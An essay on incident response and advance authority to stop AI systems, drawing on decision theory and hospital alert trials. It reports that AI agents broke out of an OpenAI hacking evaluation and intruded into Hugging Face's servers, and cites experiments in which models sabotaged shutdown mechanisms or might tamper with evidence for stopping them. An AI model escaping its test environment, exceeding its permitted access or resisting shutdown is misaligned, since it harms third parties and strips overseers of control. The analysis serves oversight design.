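# Advance authority to stop an AI system, and what incident detection achieves without it

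## The steps between a warning and a stop

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its operators permitted in a way that could cause harm. The person who notices an incident and the person who has to halt the system are often different people, sometimes in different companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production servers and shut it out. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents and said it did not know which model powered them. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had broken out of an internal test of hacking skill.

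Hugging Face stopped an intrusion whose source it could not identify, but it could not switch off the agents, which ran on OpenAI's machines. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI first acted to contain it on 20 July.

### Five steps

Between a signal and a system that has really stopped lie five steps: detection, assessment, decision, execution, and a check that the stop worked.

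Detection happens when a person or monitor picks up a signal that an incident is under way. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a response plan for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It lists many possible sources for the signal, including automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, outside testers, user complaints and newspapers. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a developer learns from investigative journalists that agents built on its model are helping to destabilise a small country.

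Next, someone has to work out what the signal means. In a large company, this is usually the job of an analyst in the security operations centre, a team that watches the company's systems around the clock. The analyst may be looking at a real incident, a false alarm, or an approved activity that resembles an attack, such as a planned break-in test. AI developers have trouble with this last case because a test of hacking skill is supposed to look like hacking. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for ways in. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using a software-package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

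Hugging Face had trouble at the same step. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze of the company's later, longer report, describes several security tools that produced signals during the attack. Nobody raised the severity of these signals, so they were not connected while the agents were still at work. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

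If the analyst cannot settle the matter or is not allowed to act on it, they must pass the signal to someone with more knowledge or authority, which is called escalation. In the plan by O'Brien and colleagues, the signal goes from the analyst to the director of the operations centre, and then to the chief information security officer, the executive responsible for security.

After a warning is detected, someone must decide whether to order an intervention. The time between detection and the order is the decision delay. O'Brien and colleagues count the decision as part of execution, which is reasonable in a manual for engineers but obscures the fact that a response can stall at this step even when every tool works. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues treat detection,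 escalation and containment separately. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident, in which people can no longer constrain an autonomous AI system, should trigger an emergency response. A warning could therefore pass through every level of escalation and reach an executive who had no rule for responding to it. That finding dates from July 2025, and OpenAI's report of August 2026 describes severity-based triggers as under development.

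Engineers and the operators of the computers carry out the order. They revoke passwords and digital keys, close accounts, cut network connections or end running jobs. O'Brien and colleagues also include notifying customers and public authorities in this step, as well as moving customers whose safety depends on the model to a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

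The last step is easy to leave out because the work seems finished once engineers have carried out the order. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload of the research model family behind the intrusion was shut down. On 29 July, they found another version in that family still running with little traffic and shut it down too.

### From a slower service to a full shutdown

An intervention is any action that halts, restricts or rolls back a system. A full halt is the strongest kind. Restrictions leave the system running, and the mildest is to slow the service, for example by capping the number of prompts users may send in an hour. A developer can also block particular accounts, serve only an approved list of users, or limit the system's access to tools such as web browsing and other companies' software. A stronger restriction is to switch off a capability, for example by filtering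 out a whole class of outputs, such as computer code that resembles malware, or by withdrawing the option to retrain the model for special purposes.

Rollback replaces the running version with an earlier one, so customers still have a service, though usually a weaker one. Withdrawal takes the model off the market. Full shutdown means halting every running copy of the model or cutting power to the machines that host it. In the extreme case, the developer also destroys the model. O'Brien and colleagues group withdrawal and powering off together, but they are separate steps. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face could not be withdrawn because it had never been on sale.

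The steps run from mild to severe in their effect on the AI system, but their effects on people may follow a different order. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model and, in some industries, cause deaths. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either, and worry that companies will hesitate longer when more depends on a model. Their toolkit also depends on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer can't enforce most of these measures once anyone can download the model and run it at home.

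A developer may also lack the particular intervention that a situation calls for. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another frontier developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that prompted the order.

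### Ability, right and duty

An advance authorisation is a decision, made before any incident, that a named person or mechanism may carry out a specified intervention when a specified trigger occurs. The trigger is the evidence or measured condition that permits or requires the intervention. If the authorisation is complete, nobody has to ask during an incident who has the authority to intervene.

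Many plans don't give anyone advance authority to stop an AI system. O'Brien and colleagues give a worked example for biological weapons, in which the trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The prepared response is to restrict the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers and give everyone else the previous generation. But the response begins with an emergency meeting. Although the trigger and intervention are set in advance, the authority to act still depends on a discussion among people who may be asleep or disagree. O'Brien and colleagues do tell developers to write down who decides, and who takes over when the top people can't be reached, but they leave developers to work out how to divide the authority.

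The ability to stop a system depends on machinery and access, the right to order a stop depends on permission, and a duty to stop it makes inaction a failure to do one's job. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, where his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes. Any of them was free to press the marked stop button beside them, but none had a duty to do so. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. By contrast, when the government asserted a right to have certain users cut off in its June order to Anthropic, the company had no means of cutting off only those users.

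OpenAI's new rules for its own tests, written after the Hugging Face incident, contain all of these elements. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. They have the right to end the experiment, and a duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to terminate the evaluation if nobody answers the page, and tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company, so part of the technical ability was still missing in August. In June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, an unresolved alert is reason enough to pause. For larger decisions, such as isolating whole systems or approving a return to normal operation, the same report lists clarifying "decision rights" as work still to be done.

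An automatic stop would act even when nobody answers. A machine carries it out when a trigger that people set in advance is met, with no human decision at that moment. A standing human authority leaves the final decision to a person at the time. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where a person would be too slow, because nobody can take back a pathogen design once it has reached a user, or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) once a thief has copied them. They also want human authority, because no list of triggers will cover every failure and because cutting off an attacker at once is sometimes a mistake. Defenders may prefer to watch for a while and learn how to keep the attacker out for good. The authority need not belong to senior managers, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker could pull a cord to halt the work.

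### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a stop is as much an institution as a device, and that people setting up any arrangement for stopping a machine have to answer four questions. What can people stop, at which point, how fast, and what harm would the stop itself cause? Who may stop it? What evidence justifies stopping it? Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the danger? He compares the answers in four settings.

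| Setting | What can people stop? | Who may stop it? | On what evidence? | Whose knowledge counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain sight | Any bystander's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in a fixed order, since an abrupt halt is itself dangerous | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Thresholds in technical standards and licences | Certified experts' and officials' |
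| Railway | One train, with effects on the others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers check it and act | Rulebooks for each role | Passengers' and professionals' |
| AI agents | Parts of a system spread over several companies | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Developer, deployer and user each know a part |

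The last row is the hardest in every column, and Perez adds that an AI agent, unlike the other machines, may work around the stop or tamper with the evidence for stopping it. How often this would happen outside the laboratory is uncertain. He cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, but also a test built from ordinary, harmless tasks in which models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, among the lowest rates for the misbehaviours it measured. He also points out that a model only produces output. A separate program turns that output into action, and because the program is conventional software, people can halt it by revoking a key or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This works only if somebody controls the program and is entitled to cut it off, which leads back to the second question.

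Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the authority to act in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents. A system that someone halts before it does harm may never enter such a database, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often early warnings succeed.

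### Two simple answers

Does detecting an incident help if nobody has decided in advance who may act on it? One simple answer is that detection is worthless without authority, because an alarm that no one may act on only records the damage. The opposite answer is that better detection is enough, because people who see a danger early and clearly will find a way to stop it even without formal powers.

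Hugging Face's response can be read either way. No special rule about rogue AI agents authorised it, which seems to support the case for detection, but the company was acting on its own servers, where its authority to cut off an intruder was never in doubt. OpenAI's account counts more strongly against the case for detection. The company says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the alert of 27 June had already given its responders two weeks.

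## When a warning can change the outcome

An extra day of warning is valuable only if someone would act differently because of it. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (2021) defines this as the expected loss from choosing without a signal minus the expected loss from choosing with it. In both cases, people choose the action that looks best given what they know.

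*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) works out when a laboratory test has no value. A doctor thinks a patient has a disease with probability p and chooses the treatment with the highest expected benefit. A test result will raise or lower that probability, but the average over all possible results is still p. If the same treatment is best after every possible result, the expected benefit is therefore the same with or without the test. The test then has no value, however accurate it is, and its price and the wait make it a net loss. It has positive value only if the doctor would choose different treatments after at least two of the possible results. The paper also shows that making a test more sensitive adds no value as long as the doctor would choose the same treatment after a positive and a negative result.

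An analyst who is only allowed to keep watching is in the same position. Their best permitted action is the same before and after an alarm, so a better monitor would not reduce the harm either.

Usually there is some chance that somebody will act. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf* (2004), add that chance to the standard model of weather warnings and call it q. If a storm has probability p, protection costs C and an unprotected person loses L, the expected cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. With no warning it is pL. Subtracting one from the other gives

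saving from the warning = q × (pL − C)

If q is zero, the warning saves nothing, and halving q halves the saving, however good the forecast. Their q accounts for people who don't comply with a warning, but the same arithmetic applies to people who believe the warning and aren't allowed to act on it. Authority without detection doesn't help either because, as Perez points out, people cannot aim a stop at conduct that nobody has observed. Japan's AI Safety Institute treats observability and controllability as the two conditions for responding to an incident.

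### The time budget

A response that somebody has authorised can still come too late. To be in time it has to satisfy

detection time + decision delay + execution time < time to serious harm

with every interval counted from the start of the incident. Plant engineers make this comparison as a matter of routine and call the right-hand side the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, follows the international standard IEC 61508-2: it is the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that results if the safety function does not operate.

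In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on automatic safety systems, Dearden (2022) measures response time from the reading that trips the system rather than from the original fault, because nobody may know when the fault began. If a company used this convention for AI, it would leave out the time taken to detect a problem, so its staff could meet every target for responding to alarms and still act too late.

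Dearden requires the sensor, the logic and the final element (often a valve) to finish their work within the process safety time, minus an allowance for an imprecise trip setting. Engineers commonly aim for half the available time. The margin allows for sticking valves and fouled sensors, which slow the system as it ages. Aiming for half leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year for ten years. People's response times can also lengthen, for instance when someone on a call list changes jobs, so it makes sense to leave a margin for them and to test them too.

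After a fuel depot at Buncefield in England exploded in 2005, Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group explained how to allow for an operator's response in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return. In one of the group's worked examples, fuel flows into a tank 20 metres high at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shut-off takes two minutes, during which another 40 cubic metres arrive, so it has to trip 8 centimetres below the top. The example allows five minutes for the operator to respond to an earlier alarm. Up to 100 cubic metres arrive in that time, so the alarm has to sound 20 centimetres below the shut-off's trip level. If the operator first needed 15 minutes to reach a manager, the alarm would have to be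 another 60 centimetres lower.

The group advised caution before crediting an alarm with any reduction in risk when the operator may have to refer the decision to a supervisor. Even for an ordinary alarm without that problem, it let engineers assume no better than one failure in ten.

A working alarm can also come too late to change the outcome. *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a store of flammable liquids where the last high-level alarm was set to go off at 99% of the tank's height. A tank could have overflowed before anyone stopped the flow. None had, because the employee who ordered solvents never bought more than would fill a tank to 85%. Nobody had written this habit into a procedure.

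These times all vary. Work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore treats both the time an operator needs and the time available as ranges, and considers the probability that the first exceeds the second. An average can hide this risk. For example, an incident might take four hours to become serious, at a company whose executives decide within one hour three times out of four but need eight hours the fourth time, perhaps because it is night. They take less than three hours on average but are late a quarter of the time. The NRC method also treats coordination between teams as a separate task, alongside detection, understanding, decision-making and action, which is relevant where one company sees the problem and another controls the machines.

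### What a minute of delay costs

The time budget treats a response as either in time or late, but many kinds of harm build up for as long as the system runs. Let T be the whole time from the start of the incident to the stop. If harm accrues at a constant rate h, then

loss = h × T

If the rate starts at h and doubles every D minutes, then

loss = (h × D / 0.69) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Both formulas include detection and decision time only through their total, T, so saving a minute on deciding has the same effect as saving a minute on detecting. Shortening the decision delay is the better choice when more minutes can be cut from it, or when those minutes are easier to remove.

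In a hypothetical incident, detection takes 60 minutes, the decision to act takes 240 and execution takes 10. Instant detection would save 60 minutes, while cutting the decision to 10 minutes would save 230. If harm accrues at a constant rate, the first change reduces the loss by 19% and the second by 74%. If the rate of harm doubles every half hour, the first change divides the loss by four and the second by about 240. Faster detection matters more when detection is the slow part. The break-in at Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI first acted, so a quicker decision at that point could not have shortened it.

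Faster detection also has a price that faster authority may not have. A monitor has to gather some evidence before it raises an alarm, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the mathematics, describes the trade-off: a higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower limit for the delay. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

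shortest possible delay ≈ (log N + log(1/F)) / c

where N is the length of the watch, F is the probability of a false alarm, and c is larger when the incident changes the data more plainly. Because of the logarithm, a monitor already at this limit pays for each further minute by multiplying its false-alarm probability by the same factor.

Deciding in advance who may stop the system saves only the time people would spend waiting for someone with that authority, and it doesn't make the monitor less accurate. People spend the rest of the decision delay checking whether the alarm is real, and if they skip that check, they will stop the system for more false alarms.

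### The probability above which stopping pays

When an alarm sounds, the person on duty can stop the system now or wait until the facts are clear. Stopping it causes a loss of C, for example from interrupted service. If the incident is real, waiting allows further harm of L, and somebody will still have to stop the system eventually.

| | Real incident (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) |
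|---|---|---|
| Stop now | C | C |
| Wait | C + L | 0 |

Stopping now costs C whatever the truth turns out to be. Waiting costs p × (C + L) on average. Stopping now is therefore cheaper when p is above

p* = C / (C + L)

The cost of the stop matters only for false alarms, since in a real incident it comes due either way.

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European weather centre ECMWF, advises forecast users to take precautions when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, which is 10% if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss. This rule looks different from the one here only because it defines L differently. Its L is everything an unprotected person loses, whereas here L is only the extra harm from waiting, and the later stop is added separately.

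Doctors have had the same formula since Pauker and Kassirer proposed their threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). Here B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

### A worked example

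This example and its numbers are invented. An AI agent pays a company's suppliers and issues refunds. When it goes wrong, it causes $4,000 of harm a minute. Only executives may intervene, and getting a decision from them takes 240 minutes, so L is $960,000. The engineer on call could restrict the agent by cutting off its access to payments, which costs $40,000 in delayed business, or shut it down, which costs $400,000. We assume for now that either action would end the harm at once and that the executives always make the right decision.

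The restriction pays above 40,000 / 1,000,000, or 4%. The shutdown pays above 400,000 / 1,360,000, or about 29%.

A monitor checks the agent at regular intervals, and one check in 1,000 falls during an incident. The monitor catches 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, it catches 90 of the 100 incidents and raises 999 false alarms, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

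Since 8% lies between the two thresholds, the engineer should restrict the agent at once and escalate the decision to shut it down. The company can write this rule down beforehand. The totals for 100,000 checks show how much the two interventions differ.

| | Restrict on every alarm | Shut down on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which it pays | 4% | 29% |
| Harm averted in 90 real incidents | $86.4 million | $86.4 million |
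| Cost of 999 false alarms | $40.0 million | $399.6 million |
| Net result against waiting | $46.4 million gained | $313.2 million lost |

Advance authority to restrict the agent is worth about $43,000 per alarm, but a standing order to shut it down on the same alarm would lose about $288,000 each time.

A better monitor would change this. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the condition a warning system must meet. In the terms used here, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must exceed C/L times the odds against an incident. For the shutdown, that threshold is about 416, and the monitor's ratio is 90. At the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.2%.

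The engineer could instead run an independent check. If it is as accurate as the monitor, a positive result raises the probability from 8% to 89% and a negative one lowers it to under 1%. The engineer would act differently on the two results, so the check has value by Allenbrand's criterion. However, if the agent is still causing harm during the check, 20 minutes of checking costs $80,000. Restricting the agent first greatly reduces that cost.

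In practice, a restriction might not prevent all the harm. At 8%, this one is still worth its cost if it prevents a little under half. If it prevents 80%, an early shutdown can prevent only the remaining $192,000 of harm, which raises the shutdown threshold from 29% to 68% and weakens the case for also letting the engineer shut the agent down.

The threshold for the restriction also depends on whose losses the company counts. If nine tenths of the harm falls on suppliers and customers, and the company counts only its own tenth, L drops to $96,000. The threshold then rises to 29%, and at 8% the engineer would have to leave the agent running. Perez observes that the party best placed to evaluate an AI system also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running, and this party will often supply the figures.

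### What detection yields without a power to stop

Someone who can't stop an AI system can still warn others, an option the argument so far has left out. That argument supports the claim that detection is worthless without authority only because it limited the person on duty to stopping the system or waiting. A supplier who hears that the agent is misbehaving can refuse its orders, and a customer can close the account it uses. These warnings work by reaching people who have authority, if only over their own operations, as Hugging Face had over its own servers.

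Someone who notices an incident can also save the logs before they disappear, so engineers can find the fault later. Repairing a fault often requires no emergency authority. In the AIChE bulletin's example, no tank was overflowing when the team discovered the badly placed alarms. The plant used a temporary filling procedure until workers could install new level devices.

Other benefits come after the harm is done. According to *Buncefield 20 years on*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, investigators secured convictions against five companies, which paid almost £10 million in fines and costs. The investigations also led to stronger standards for storing and transferring fuel. Learning of a failure can persuade people to grant the missing authority, as it did at OpenAI after the July break-in. Buncefield shows the value of finding causes more than the value of early warning, because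 an explosion is hard to miss and the investigators could have learned what they did without any alarm beforehand.

These benefits can go into the formula as a separate term W:

value of the warning = q × (pL − C) + W

Detection generally has some value (W) even when nobody has the authority to stop the system, but most of that value goes to people in later incidents. If only a stop would prevent the harm in the current incident, and nobody has the authority to order one in time, the alarm does not prevent that harm.

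### Where the model fails

The base rate is the least reliable number in the example. If one check in 10,000 fell during an incident, an alarm would be real less than 1% of the time and the engineer should do nothing yet. If it were one in 100, an alarm would be real 48% of the time and the engineer should shut the agent down. When costs and benefits are disputed, Allenbrand suggests varying the figures and reporting the range over which the best action stays the same. The company can do this with the base rate too. "Restrict now, escalate the shutdown" is the best action for any base rate between roughly 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 220, so people can agree on the rule without agreeing on the exact rate. For a kind of incident that has never happened, they have no record from which to judge whether the true rate lies in that range.

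The formula also assumes that the probability of an incident and the size of the harm are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment should prevent, because the formula then counts that outcome twice. A company that calls something an incident only after serious damage would make the same mistake. In medicine, the remedy is to assume the patient has the disease and estimate how much harm is likely without treatment. Treatment is worthwhile when that estimate is greater than the harm the treatment does, divided by the fraction of the expected harm it prevents. OpenAI's responders faced a question more like this one in June, when they knew the cause of the port sweep but not how much harm could follow.

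Expected values are a poor guide when someone could not survive the loss. Stephenson illustrates this with a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average loss is lowest when the forecaster raises false alarms on 8% of harmless days, but minimizing the loss in a very bad month requires accepting false alarms on 23% of harmless days. An operator who fears one enormous loss more than many small ones should therefore intervene more readily than the simple threshold suggests.

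Stephenson's losses are sums of money, but for irreversible harms, such as deaths or the theft of a model's weights, there may be no defensible figure for L. Treating L as unlimited lowers the threshold to zero, so people would have to stop the system at the slightest suspicion. Nobody could run a useful service that way, so someone has to set the threshold by judgement.

The last difficulty is a stop that itself does harm. The formula treats a stop now and a stop later as equally expensive, but an abrupt halt may be much worse than an orderly one, as in a chemical plant or a hospital that depends on the system. The threshold then becomes

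p* = cost of stopping now / (cost of stopping later + L)

If an immediate shutdown in the example cost $1 million and an orderly one four hours later still cost $400,000, the engineer would need to be 74% sure that the incident was real, rather than 29%, to justify shutting down immediately. If the immediate shutdown cost more than $1.36 million, even certainty would not justify it.

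## What alerts achieve with and without a response behind them

In Roulston and Smith's formula, a warning saves nothing if q, the chance that anyone acts on it, is zero. Researchers can rarely test this under controlled conditions, but they can in hospitals. Patients on ordinary wards often show signs of trouble hours before a crisis, and a hospital can show staff alerts about some patients while withholding them for others.

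### The two halves of a rapid response system

*Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* (2026) divides a rapid response system into two parts. The "afferent limb" handles detection by monitoring patients for signs that meet set criteria. When a patient meets one, the "efferent limb", usually staff with critical-care skills, comes to the bedside, decides what to do and carries it out.

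Hospitals created rapid response teams because the ordinary chain of command was too slow. Nurses recorded the signs that a patient was deteriorating but had neither the authority nor the training to act on them, according to *Rapid response systems* (2008). They relied on junior doctors, who often knew little about resuscitation and passed the problem to more senior doctors. Formal consultation between specialists could take hours or days.

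In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team. Ward nurses and doctors are authorised in advance to call such a team directly when a patient meets written criteria, and the team is authorised to start treatment without waiting for the patient's own specialist. Typical criteria are a pulse below 40 or above 140, or a systolic blood pressure below 90. Staff may also call simply because they are seriously worried, a deliberately loose criterion that covers dangers nobody thought to list.

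### A right to call that staff often left unused

In the MERIT trial, Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to keep only their existing cardiac arrest team. After four months of training at the 12 hospitals, the researchers spent six months counting cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care in both groups.

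Where staff had the new right, they called emergency teams 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 elsewhere. Patients did not detectably benefit. Hospitals with the new teams had 5.31 of the counted events per 1,000 admissions, and the others had 5.86. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more, so the data roughly fit any true effect from a cut of two fifths to a rise of a third.

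Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small. The trial's researchers had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30% reduction. But the events were rarer than expected and the hospitals more varied, so they would have needed more than 100 hospitals.

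Staff also often failed to call the team. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and then went to intensive care unplanned, compared with 9% in the control hospitals, where staff could call only the cardiac arrest team. Among patients who met the criteria and then had a cardiac arrest or died unexpectedly, the call rate was about the same in both groups, according to The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams*. MERIT is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving staff a right to summon help than about the effect of the help itself.

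Hospitals whose own studies report fewer arrests or deaths tend to record 26 to 56 calls per 1,000 admissions, three to six times MERIT's rate. Most of those studies compare the same hospital before and after it introduced a team. Buist, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, report that cardiac arrests at their hospital halved within three years of the team's arrival in 1996, but acknowledge that critics object to this kind of comparison. MERIT's results lend some support to that objection, because arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial both in hospitals that introduced a team and in those that did not. A before-and-after study at one of the 12 hospitals that introduced a team could have attributed to it an improvement that would have happened anyway.

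Two later analyses of MERIT's data favour early action more clearly. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2015), in *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality*, examined 3,135 calls and found that staff had made almost a third of them more than 15 minutes after someone had recorded the danger signs. Patients with late calls had 1.79 times the odds of dying (95% interval 1.43 to 2.27), after adjustment for other differences. Staff had already detected the danger signs in these cases but called late, so the figure is close to a direct measure of the harm from delayed decisions. But the study did not assign delays at random. Late calls were more common at night and among patients over 75, and adjustment may not remove every such difference.

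The other analysis is weaker than it looks. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (Chen, Bellomo and colleagues, 2009) used data on 741,744 admissions. For each 10% increase in the proportion of calls that were early, there were 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests per 10,000 admissions (1.4 to 2.6) and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths (0.5 to 1.4). But an early call was defined as one not associated with an arrest or death, so a call for an arrest automatically lowers the proportion of early calls. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if the teams did no good. Chen and colleagues found no such relationship for unplanned admissions to intensive care.

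### The same alert sent to nurses and then to a response team

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis ran two trials with the same prediction software. The software alerted ward nurses in the first trial and the hospital's rapid response team in the second.

In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned eight wards with about 20,000 patients to two groups. On four wards, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, received the alerts by pager. On the other four, the software stored the alerts without showing them to anyone.

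The software was good at picking out patients in danger. About 10% of flagged patients died, compared with 1% of the rest. Half of the alerts before a death came at least eight hours ahead, and the median alert before a move to intensive care came 25.5 hours ahead.

The warnings did not detectably reduce deaths. On the wards that received alerts, 127 of 1,194 flagged patients died, compared with 117 of 1,159 on the other wards. The paper gives no interval for this comparison, but a standard calculation from its counts gives a relative risk of death of 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.34. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because patients on the same ward share staff.

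These nurses had some power to act. The researchers told them to phone the responsible doctor, or to call the rapid response team if the patient already looked much worse. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the problem was relying on those phone calls and having no specific, effective treatment attached to the alert.

The second trial, reported in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014), sent alerts directly to a responder. It randomised 571 flagged patients individually. For half of them, the alert went to the mobile phone of the response team's nurse, who had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. For the other half, the software hid the alert from all clinical staff.

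Again there was little difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care. In the alert group 7.3% of patients died, against 7.7% in the other group (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.51 to 1.76), and 17.8% were transferred to intensive care, against 18.2% (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.64 to 1.49). Patients in the alert group went home about a day earlier on average.

This is weak evidence against the idea that an alert needs only a response team to work. The researchers sized the trial to detect a large fall in transfers to intensive care, from 20% to 12%, and the confidence interval for deaths runs from about half the odds to three quarters higher odds. The patients with hidden alerts also had a response team. Ward staff called it for 16.5% of them within a day, and had become steadily more willing to call it since 2009. Kollef and colleagues also admit that a transfer to intensive care is an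 awkward measure of failure, since it may be what a patient needs.

### Alerts that did not help, and one that may have done harm

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that software can detect from routine blood tests. It is a useful comparison because it is fairly easy to detect but not easy to treat.

*A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* summarises an early trial by Wilson and colleagues. An automatic page linking to treatment guidelines went to the doctor and pharmacist of 1,201 patients, while 1,192 received standard care. Doctors went on managing acute kidney injury much as before, and by Allenbrand's criterion such an alert has no value. The odds ratio for death was 1.16 (0.81 to 1.68).

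*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat of the test with 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one American health system. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the group without alerts had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without, and the relative risk of the combined outcome was 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98).

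Those two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and one bad result among several hospitals can be chance. The changes in care that researchers measured did not explain the bad result. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an alert that only informs is harmless.

Telling staff what to do was not enough to fix this. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 adults that combined a kidney alert with a care bundle, a prepared set of measures. Doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but their patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that mortality was no lower with alerts, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse. Someone can receive a warning, have the authority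 to act on it and do so, and still achieve little because the available action doesn't work well. In the formula, q is then high, but the action prevents only a small part of L.

### Programmes in which fewer patients died

Some hospitals have made warnings reach the response team faster. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it installed monitors that relayed abnormal vital signs to the team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). As in other before-and-after comparisons, other changes over the same period may explain the fall in deaths. Samsung Medical Center in Seoul went further and automated the call to the team. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using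 early warning score* (2021) reports a shorter time from abnormal signs to the call and better outcomes on general wards.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger study. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced an alert programme at 19 hospitals in stages between 2016 and 2019. The alerts went first to nurses working remotely, who read the patient's record and contacted the hospital's rapid response team if they judged the danger real. The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 such stays at hospitals that had not yet started it. The risk of death within 30 days of reaching the threshold was 16% lower with the programme (adjusted relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

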